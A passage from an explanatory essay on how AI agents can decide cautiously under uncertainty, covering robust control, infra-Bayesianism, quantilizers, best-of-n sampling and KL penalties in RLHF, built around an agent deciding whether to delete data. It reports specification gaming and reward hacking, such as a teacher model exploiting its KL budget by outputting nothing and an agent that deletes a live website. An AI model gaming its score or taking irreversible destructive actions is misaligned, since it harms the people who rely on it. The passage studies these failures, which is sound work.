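Let *π*ᵢ be the baseline probability of outcome *i*, *q*ᵢ the probability the adversary chooses instead, and *u*ᵢ the agent's utility. Relative entropy, the sum of *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) over all outcomes, measures the size of the change. It is zero if the adversary changes nothing. If each unit costs *θ*, the adversary chooses the probabilities that minimise

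Σ *q*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *θ* Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ).

At the minimum, the adversary cannot gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. This means that *u*ᵢ + *θ* log(*q*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) has the same value, *V*, for every outcome. Solving for the adversary's probabilities gives

*q*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ exp((*V* − *u*ᵢ)/*θ*).

The probabilities have to add up to one, so exp(*V*/*θ*) × Σ *π*ᵢ exp(−*u*ᵢ/*θ*) = 1. Taking logarithms gives

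*V* = −*θ* log E[exp(−*u*/*θ*)],

where E is the average under the baseline. The quantity the adversary minimises is an average of terms that all equal *V*, so *V* is also the value of the action to the agent.

In the storage problem, with a baseline chance of 0.1% that somebody needs the data and a *θ* of 1,000, archiving is worth about 59.9, almost the same as its ordinary expected value. Deleting is worth about −3,130, compared with an expected value of +89.9. The adversary raises the chance that somebody needs the data to 96% if the agent deletes it, but only to 0.108% if the agent archives it, because the loss from needing archived data is so small.

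The company does not need to choose *θ* precisely, because with this baseline the agent archives for any *θ* between about 3 and 4,300. Above that range, the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities is so large that the rule comes close to ordinary expected value, and the agent deletes. Below it, the penalty is so small that the rule comes close to maximin, and the agent does nothing.

The agent's choice still depends on the baseline. With a *θ* of 1,000, the agent deletes only if the baseline chance is below about 1.7 in a million, whereas an expected-value agent deletes if it is below 0.4%. This large extra margin vanishes if the baseline is zero, because the adversary cannot give any probability to an outcome that the baseline rules out, a condition stated in *Dynamic Programming* (2024). An agent that is certain a live website is a duplicate will therefore delete it at any *θ*.

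Another version of the rule replaces the penalty on relative entropy with a limit. With a baseline of 0.1%, a limit of about 0.148 lets the adversary choose any probability from zero to 5%, and the values of archiving and deleting are again 56 and −405. This version is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) works out how several such games against an adversary relate to that rule and to each other. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) notes that applied researchers use the penalty version because it is easier to handle mathematically.

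### Fear of a wrong model and dislike of risk

The formula for *V* can also be interpreted without an adversary. Because −*θ* log *x* falls as *x* rises, ranking actions by −*θ* log E[exp(−*u*/*θ*)] gives the same order as ranking them by E[−exp(−*u*/*θ*)]. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with utility function −exp(−*u*/*θ*) would rank them the same way. Economists call this exponential utility, or constant absolute risk aversion, with a coefficient of 1/*θ*.

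An agent that treats the 0.1% figure as correct but has a risk-aversion coefficient of 1/1,000 will therefore make the same choice in the storage problem as an agent that allows for error in the figure and uses a *θ* of 1,000. The company cannot tell from a one-off choice of this kind which agent it has. The same applies to an agent trained to be risk-averse.

If utilities follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2*θ*. In the storage problem, where one outcome is rare and disastrous, this simpler version values deleting at about +39 instead of −3,130. An agent that penalises only variance can therefore rate an action that risks catastrophe as mildly attractive.

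Strzalecki shows that an observer can separate the two motives by offering bets on two kinds of uncertainty. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A purely risk-averse agent that considers the colours equally likely in the second urn will value a bet on red the same for either urn. An agent that fears its model is wrong will prefer the first urn, where it knows the probabilities. If this agent values money in proportion to the amount and has a *θ* of 100, it will value a $100 bet on red at $50 for the first urn and about $38 for the second, and the observer can calculate *θ* from the $12 difference.

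The company has a practical reason to find out whether an agent is cautious because it distrusts its baseline or because it dislikes risk. Better records would give the agent grounds to become less cautious only if the cause is distrust.

The penalty version, known as multiplier preferences, also avoids a drawback of worst-case rules. Strzalecki proved that, within a broad family of uncertainty-averse rules that includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's, only this version satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. Its users therefore do not reverse their preferences on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, so a trader cannot exploit such a reversal to take their money.

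### Worst cases over many steps

An agent usually takes many actions in a row, and each affects the situation it faces next. Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent does not know these probabilities exactly, only a set of possible ones called the ambiguity set. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the worst case in that set, with later rewards counting for less. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as an active field of research since the mid-2000s.

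For a general ambiguity set, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is NP-hard (*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, 2026), so no known method is fast on all large problems. Researchers therefore usually assume that the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. The agent can then work backwards from later steps to earlier ones, finding the worst case for each action and choosing the action whose worst case is best.

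This assumption can make an agent too pessimistic. Suppose the agent knows that a lawsuit will require exactly one of two data stores, but not which one. Archiving both is certain to gain 40, because the agent gains 60 on the store that isn't needed and loses 20 on the one that is. A rectangular adversary chooses separately for each store, so it can require both, and archiving both appears to lose 40. The agent does nothing, only because its calculation ignores the fact that the lawsuit can't require both stores.

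Under a milder form, s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action within it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément also covers non-rectangular sets, including one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how often the adversary can depart from the expected probabilities. Such a set would suit the lawsuit example better.

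### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent that learns also has to revise its ambiguity set as evidence comes in. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set is the obvious method, but it can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. In 2020, AI safety theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing an alternative called infra-Bayesianism.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* represents the agent's beliefs as a set of weighted measures. Each consists of a probability distribution *μ* over possible histories, a weight *λ* and a fixed amount *b*. Under one such measure, a plan with payoff *f* is worth *λ*E*μ*[*f*] + *b*. The agent values each plan at its lowest worth under any measure in the set, then chooses the plan with the highest value. When the agent has good grounds for assigning probabilities to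 possibilities, it averages over them as a Bayesian would; otherwise, it includes them in the set separately, without weighting them against each other.

The fixed amount *b* keeps the agent's plans consistent. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the payoff it would have expected from them to *b* instead of discarding it. Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which the trader used to exploit the worst-case agent, shows why this helps. The agent holds a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow, and will soon learn whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent can keep its bet on black or switch to red.

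Suppose *B* of the 60 unknown balls are black. Before the draw, keeping the bet wins with probability 60/90 whatever *B* is, so it is worth about $67. A plan to switch to red if the ball is not yellow wins with probability (90 − *B*)/90, which could be as low as one third, so its worst case is about $33. The agent therefore plans to keep the bet. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the probability of black could be zero, while the probability of red is at least one third, so the agent abandons its plan and pays the trader to switch.

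An infra-Bayesian agent adds the payoff it would have expected from a yellow ball, 100 × (60 − *B*)/90, to *b*. Keeping black is worth 100 × *B*/90 plus that amount, which is $67 whatever *B* is. Switching to red is worth 100 × 30/90 plus the same amount, which may be as little as $33. (The agent also rescales these values, which does not change their order.) The agent therefore keeps its bet, and the trader gets no second payment. The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choices depend partly on events it knows did not happen.

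If the set contains only one measure, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning. In four simple simulations of this case, the two kinds of agent behaved identically.

Infra-Bayesianism also applies when others predict the agent's behaviour and react to it, as staff might when they learn that an agent deletes files nobody opens. The researchers tested this on Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1, and a predictor has put $10 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the better option. But it was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn anything.

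### The trap bandit experiment

The same researchers tested whether an infra-Bayesian agent avoids disasters while it learns. They again had agents choose repeatedly between two slot machines, or "arms", a setup called a bandit. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. A safe world had only these payoffs, while in a risky world the better-paying arm was also a trap that sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The reported results are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull and 100 pulls per run.

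The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave the higher reward, but none to whether the world was risky. Two kinds of Bayesian agent started with a definite prior probability that the world was risky. The greedy kind always took the arm with the highest expected value. The other used Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acting as if it were true. The researchers compared the agents in two settings, one where 99% of worlds were risky and one where 1% were. They measured regret as expected loss relative to the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

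| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
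| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had far fewer catastrophes than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no fewer than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. Its advantage was that it did not need to be given the right prior. If the trap is 1%, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less in expected value than the safe arm, so a median regret of 9.6 means the agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while learning which arm was which, and then avoided it.

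In mostly safe worlds, this caution reduced the agent's earnings from about 70 per run to about 30. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. The Bayesian agents earned close to 70, but had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs. Which result is better depends on whether the agent's owner could survive a loss of 1,000.

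The wrong prior was also off by a very large factor. With a 1% trap, a greedy Bayesian prefers the lower-paying arm once it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, so a prior of 50%, or even 10%, would have made it cautious too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a confident and wrong prior is dangerous, but weaker evidence that an agent has to abandon priors to be safe.

All the agents had the trap among their hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided it because its designers had specified that the higher-reward arm might be a trap, and how bad the trap would be. A worst-case rule considers only the cases on the agent's list, so this agent would have fallen into an unlisted trap as easily as the others. The researchers also limited their program to problems with few outcomes and no changing states, whereas an agent that works on a company's computer systems has to handle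 many outcomes and changing states.

### Who chooses the ambiguity set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem recovers a set of probability distributions from choices somebody already makes, so it does not help a designer decide how a new agent should choose. Hansen and Sargent likewise observe that the axioms behind their rule do not determine how much to penalise departures from the baseline. Someone therefore has to supply the set for the first rule or the penalty for the second.

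Records are one way to set an upper limit on the chance that someone needs a store. If a company has seen 59 comparable stores and nobody needed any of them, it can put the chance below 5% with 95% confidence. Three such stores are enough to put it below 75%, which is all a maxmin agent needs to archive instead of doing nothing. To delete, it would need about 750. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence for the action that could ruin the company, but this difference exists only because archiving is available. If the agent could only delete or do nothing, the upper limit would have to be below about 1%, and the company would need some 300 records before the agent did anything.

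Without records, a company might ask several experts and set a range that includes all their estimates, but the most pessimistic estimate then determines the decision. If four experts say 1% and a fifth says 80%, the worst case for archiving is −4 and the agent does nothing. Personal interests may also affect the range. A manager who has to cut the storage bill would like a narrow one, while a lawyer who would take the blame for missing data would like a wide one. Neither should set the range alone, and an agent rewarded for savings should not set it at all.

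Engineers and economists often choose *θ* by checking whether the available data could show that the adversary's model is false. This method uses "detection error probabilities", and Strzalecki calls it heuristic. In the storage problem, a *θ* of 1,000 lets the adversary raise the chance that someone will need the deleted store to 96%. One comparable store that nobody needed would be strong evidence against that figure, so a company with any records could consider this *θ* too low. At 4,300, the adversary raises the chance only to about 1%, and the company would need about 300 records to rule that out. The agent still archives when *θ* is just below 4,300, so a company with fewer records has a good argument for archiving.

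Hansen and Sargent recommend examining the calculated worst-case probabilities, although they do not intend them as anyone's actual beliefs. An owner who sees the 96% can ask whether such a world is conceivable, which is easier than judging a value of *θ*. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, the decision-maker starts with a small family of simple models, chosen from prior knowledge, and is unsure how to weight them. The decision-maker also considers, at a penalty, less tidy models that are statistically close to each of these. This lets people who know the subject choose the main possibilities while allowing for the likelihood that none is exactly right.

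An agent might also learn its set of possible distributions, called a credal set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies a bandit in which each arm has its own fixed credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set every time the agent pulls the arm. The agent knows only a class of hypotheses about these sets. Kosoy measures regret against the best worst-case value the agent could have achieved if it had known the sets, and proves a limit on that regret for certain classes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) contrasts this kind of learning with a related approach in which the agent knows the credal set from the start.

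Learning would reduce the agent's dependence on its designer's guesses, though the designer still chooses the class of hypotheses. Learning also helps little with catastrophic actions, because the agent finds out what an action can do by taking it. It could observe the worst result of deleting data only by destroying data that somebody needs.

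## Mild optimisation: staying close to ordinary actions

In mild optimisation, or soft optimisation, an agent looks for actions that score well but stays close to a base distribution of actions that people ordinarily take. People's habits reflect some of the knowledge that an agent cannot safely gain by experiment. For example, people have run storage systems for decades, and administrators seldom delete data they cannot identify, even if none of them could quantify the danger.

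### How a proxy score goes wrong

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a proxy score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases where agents scored well without doing what their designers intended. An agent playing a boat-racing game drove in a small circle, collecting the same bonus repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast walking instead evolved large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. In ordinary play or walking, a higher score does mean better performance, but this stops being true at the extremes, where a strong optimiser searches.

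In the storage problem, the score is the money saved (100 for deleting, 60 for archiving), which leaves out what happens if somebody needs the data. An agent that maximises the score will delete, the action for which the score is most wrong. Deleting may score well because it sacrifices something the score omits, whereas in the optimizer's curse high scores are misleading because of random errors.

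### The quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring 10% of what people do. With *q* = 1, it imitates people, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions people sometimes take.

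Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cut-off get *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, and actions below it get zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

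expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)*h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

The proof requires no other assumptions about *h*, so nobody has to know what the harms are, how large or how likely. Unlike a loss budget or a worst-case rule, the quantilizer's bound also covers losses nobody listed, such as a live service that breaks when the agent moves its files. The company needs only some reason to believe that ordinary practice does a tolerable amount of harm on average.

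Suppose employees who come across such a store do nothing 50% of the time, archive it 49.9% of the time and delete it 0.1% of the time. With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth consists of all the deletions (0.1%) and some of the archiving (9.9%). The quantilizer therefore archives 99% of the time and deletes 1% of the time. It is much more useful than the average employee, who does nothing half the time, but it is ten times as likely to cause a disaster by deleting the store.

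The table shows results for other values of *q*. The last column is the average score minus the largest possible hidden harm, assuming that ordinary practice does $5,000 of unrecorded harm per store on average.

| *q* | Do nothing | Archive | Delete | Average score | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 60.4 | 10.4 |
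| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 64.0 | −436 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100.0 | −4,900 |

The best choice here is 0.5. Archiving is so common that the agent needs very little selection to reach it, and lowering the value to 0.1 gains about $300 per store but makes deletion five times as likely. Even at 0.5, an agent that handles a thousand stores will delete two of them on average. A company that already knows deletion could ruin it should first use a loss budget to remove that option. The quantilizer then archives every time, and its bound still limits the harms that the budget missed.

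### When quantilizing is the best rule

Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee under these assumptions. If an adversary can distribute harm among the actions in any way that keeps the average harm under the base distribution at or below *k*, it will put all the harm on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is five, the expected harm can reach 5*k*. If the agent takes an action that people never take, the expected harm has no limit. A guarantee therefore requires a cap on the factor. With the cap set at 1/*q*, the agent gets the highest average score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by that factor and dropping the other actions, as a quantilizer does.

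Kosoy described the problem as a game of this kind. Quantilizing is then a worst-case rule in which the adversary chooses the harms instead of the probabilities. In Carey's analysis, quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily bad but not arbitrarily good. If the hidden loss can never exceed some amount *c*, the best guarantee comes either from maximising, which ensures the top score minus *c*, or from imitating people, which ensures their average score minus *k*. A loss budget that capped every hidden loss would therefore remove the case for quantilizing.

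If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. For example, employees who leave old data alone may be preserving evidence that will one day save the company in court. The proxy score omits this benefit, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never leaves the data alone and loses it.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel without falling. The others involved a car in a valley and a pinball machine. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a useful guarantee.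 The experiments are stronger evidence for avoiding maximisation than for choosing quantilizing over imitation.

### Limits of the guarantee

A company that chooses *q* by the results it can see will tend to set it too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the table above, the average score rises every time *q* falls, so a manager who watches only the savings would keep lowering *q* until the agent deleted something important. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether an agent could set its own threshold as it gains experience.

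The base distribution matters as much. If people deleted 1% of such stores instead of 0.1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would delete 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions often have very high or very low value. The distribution also has to come from the situation the agent is actually in. People routinely delete duplicate websites, so an agent that has mistaken a live site for a duplicate, as Grigorev's did, would treat deletion as an ordinary action.

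A long series of choices can also weaken the guarantee when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose the company has three unlabelled copies of its only customer database, and people delete each copy with an independent probability of 0.1%. They lose all three with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that independently deletes each copy with a probability of 1% loses all three with a probability of one in a million, which is a thousand times higher, although every decision respects the tenfold bound. If the harms of separate decisions add up instead, the total stays within ten times the usual amount.

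The agent could avoid this by treating the whole job as one action and drawing from the top 10% of complete plans, but it would then lose most of its usefulness. If people decide about each store independently, their plans for a thousand stores save about $30.0 million on average, and the top 10% save about $31.7 million. A quantilizer that decides store by store saves $60.4 million.

Kosoy found an intermediate approach for Markov decision processes. It compares how often the agent reaches each state with how often the people it imitates do, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest ratio. Losing the last copy is one of these states, so the penalty discourages the agent from making that loss much more common. The approach requires that the hidden harm depend on the current state and add up over time. Kosoy showed that the best policy can be computed in polynomial time if the environment's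 dynamics are known, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

The cap on probabilities applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people ask a store's owner about the store only 1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 asks at most 10% of the time, however well asking scores. If one human plan in a million would solve a hard problem, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan on each attempt. Mild optimisation is therefore better suited to tasks that people already do reasonably well than to tasks that need a plan hardly anyone would think of.

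Quantilization also partly answers Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, or build one. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. In a company where staff routinely write optimisation programs or start new AI agents, handing the job to a maximiser may not be so unlikely under the base distribution.

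### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers of language models often use best-of-*n* sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. A model produces *n* answers to a question, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The model's usual answers act as the base distribution. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most *n*. The harm bound for *n* = 10 is therefore the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and the two rules behave almost identically in the storage problem. Best-of-10 archives 98.9% of the time, deletes 1.0% of the time and does nothing 0.1% of the time.

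Taking more samples makes the agent more likely to find a better answer, but also more likely to find one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may keep rising, or it may rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing. The experiments used small language models and artificial reward errors. When higher scores meant worse answers only among the top 5% of responses, choosing less greedily improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

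This method for finding the turning point needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Developers can often get one by paying for a slower, better judge. An agent facing a loss that has never happened has no such sample, so it cannot tell in advance where to stop optimising.

In more recent tests, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems. Best-of-*n* accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. They then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they penalised those answers by subtracting its error from the reward model's score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples.

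Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative, because they penalise good unusual answers as much as bad ones. Their penalty worked less well on unfamiliar material. On a set of hard reasoning tasks unlike those the small network had trained on, ordinary best-of-*n* fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and best-of-*n* with the corrected score fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1% at 512 samples. When a proxy score is bad enough, an agent does better by choosing typical actions than by optimising the score cautiously.

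### Penalising distance from a reference model

Best-of-*n* leaves the language model itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop it from drifting too far, they usually subtract a penalty for its distance from a reference model, typically the same model before this training. The distance is the KL divergence, another name for the relative entropy that limited Hansen and Sargent's adversary. If *π* is the trained model, *π*₀ the reference model, *r* the score and *β* the strength of the penalty, training aims to maximise

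E*π*[*r*] − *β* Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)).

The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to *π*₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*). With the company's usual practice as the reference and *β* = 20, the agent archives 94% of the time, does nothing 5% of the time and deletes 1.4% of the time, much like the quantilizer. But if an accounting error doubles the recorded saving from deletion to 200, the KL-penalised agent deletes 68% of the time. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 still deletes 1% of the time, because it uses only the ranking of the scores, and deletion already ranked first.

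According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still use the KL penalty as of 2026. But some large training runs have dropped it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two projects that trained reasoning models without it, one of which argued that a model may move far from its starting point if this improves its reasoning. The paper itself calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not improve the proxy, so the paper recommends improving the reward signal.

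### Heavy-tailed errors

The accounting error is a mild case of a general weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy scores that equal true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy may achieve essentially no more true value than the reference model.

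In the proof, the agent seeks extreme scores, but only rarely. Suppose it scores above *t* with probability 10/*t*, which adds at least about 10 to its average score. If the reference model has a heavy tail and exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for *t* = 1,000 and 0.0003 for *t* = 1,000,000, so the agent gets the same gain for an ever smaller penalty. If the reference model has a light tail and exceeds *t* with probability exp(−*t*), the divergence stays close to 10.

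This matters for catastrophic actions because KL divergence is an average and allows enormous changes in the probabilities of rare events. With the heavy tail and *t* = 1,000, the agent raises the probability of an extreme action from one in a billion to one in a hundred. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could raise it to at most one in 100 million.

The problem also partly affects quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random among all actions whose score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with a small *q*. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. The harm bound for any given *q* still holds, but at high thresholds the agent takes the extra risk for almost no benefit.

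The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, so this failure may be uncommon in current RLHF. But light tails protect true value only if the errors are also independent of it, and the researchers doubt that they are. The problem would be more obvious for an agent scored on profit, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### When the reference model is itself a guess

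A company usually has to approximate the distribution of what careful people would do with a model trained to imitate them. With limited data, such a model has to give some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can exploit this. In the paper's theory, even an ideal imitator has to give some probability to people behaving in some simple new way after an unprecedented event. The agent can wait for such an event and then switch to maximising its score. The switch adds only about as much KL divergence as the information needed to describe the event and the new behaviour, and this amount grows extremely slowly with more training data.

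They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to output nothing, because the student's reply was then also empty, and an empty reply counted as neutral. Another language model rated the original teacher above this one in 89% of comparisons. A budget of 10 still produced many empty replies. Even that budget lets an agent always do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 conversations.

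Limiting total variation distance, the total amount of probability the agent moves, is no improvement on limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent maximising its score under this limit raises only the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions. In the storage problem, a limit of 10 percentage points would let the agent delete 10.1% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If one model assigns zero probability to people deleting unlabelled data, the imitator does too, and an agent with a finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator cannot choose deletion. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.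 In the extreme case, every action gets zero and the agent can only ask. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they could not test it.

### Replacements for the KL penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order *α*:

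*D*α = (1/(*α* − 1)) log Σ *π*(*a*)^*α* *π*₀(*a*)^(1 − *α*).

As *α* approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As *α* grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which the agent has raised any action's probability, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps. For values of *α* in between, the best policy under a limit on the divergence ignores actions that score below some threshold *t* and weights the rest by *π*₀(*a*)(*r*(*a*) − *t*)^(1/(*α* − 1)). Extreme scores therefore count much less than under the exponential formula. With *α* = 2 and a threshold of zero, the agent in the storage problem deletes 0.3% of the time, and the accounting error that doubles deletion's score raises this only to 0.7%.

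Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They raised the reward scores to powers of up to 10, which preserves their ranking but makes the tails much heavier, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. With the KL penalty, true quality rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. The heavy tails were created artificially because common reward models seem to have light tails on familiar questions. The results therefore show that the method works against the failure it targets, but not how often that failure happens. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the proxy score, which can no longer grow without limit. Limiting every possible harm requires a cap on how much more likely any action can become than under the base distribution, as in a quantilizer,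 if the harm's average under that distribution is all that is known.

Another approach limits the agent to the region where the reward model has enough data to make valid predictions, however far that is from the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) estimates this region and keeps the language model within it. In its tests, true quality held up at distances where the KL penalty had already failed. This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed distance does, but it may not prevent harms that are missing from the reward model's data. For example, the data may cover how much deletion saves but not the lawsuit it leads to.

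### Penalties on side effects

Side-effect penalties compare an action's consequences with those of doing nothing, not with those of what people usually do. In attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, the agent has a set of extra goals and is penalised when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Deleting a data store makes every goal that involves its contents impossible, whereas archiving it only makes those goals slower and more expensive to achieve. If the penalty were 1,000 for deleting and 10 for archiving, the agent would archive, for a net score of 50. It doesn't need to estimate whether anyone will want the data, because deletion removes the option either way. But the designer has to choose extra goals that depend on the right things, and a penalty on every change also discourages useful ones. If the old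 storage system is about to fail, rescuing the data changes what the agent can achieve about as much as deleting it from a working system would, so a large enough penalty would make the agent let the data be lost.

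## Whether a limit on losses really limits harm

A founder who puts $250,000 into a company can usually lose no more than that. If the company fails owing $1 million, limited liability means that its lenders, suppliers and customers bear the unpaid debts. The affordable-loss rule therefore limits the founder's loss, but the venture may do more harm than that.

An AI agent's stake, such as computing costs and fees, may be only a few dollars in a task where one command can do $10 million of damage. Even the storage table, which lists the company's whole loss, leaves out what customers could lose if their records are in the store, so a loss budget based on it leaves that out too.

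### Harm to other people

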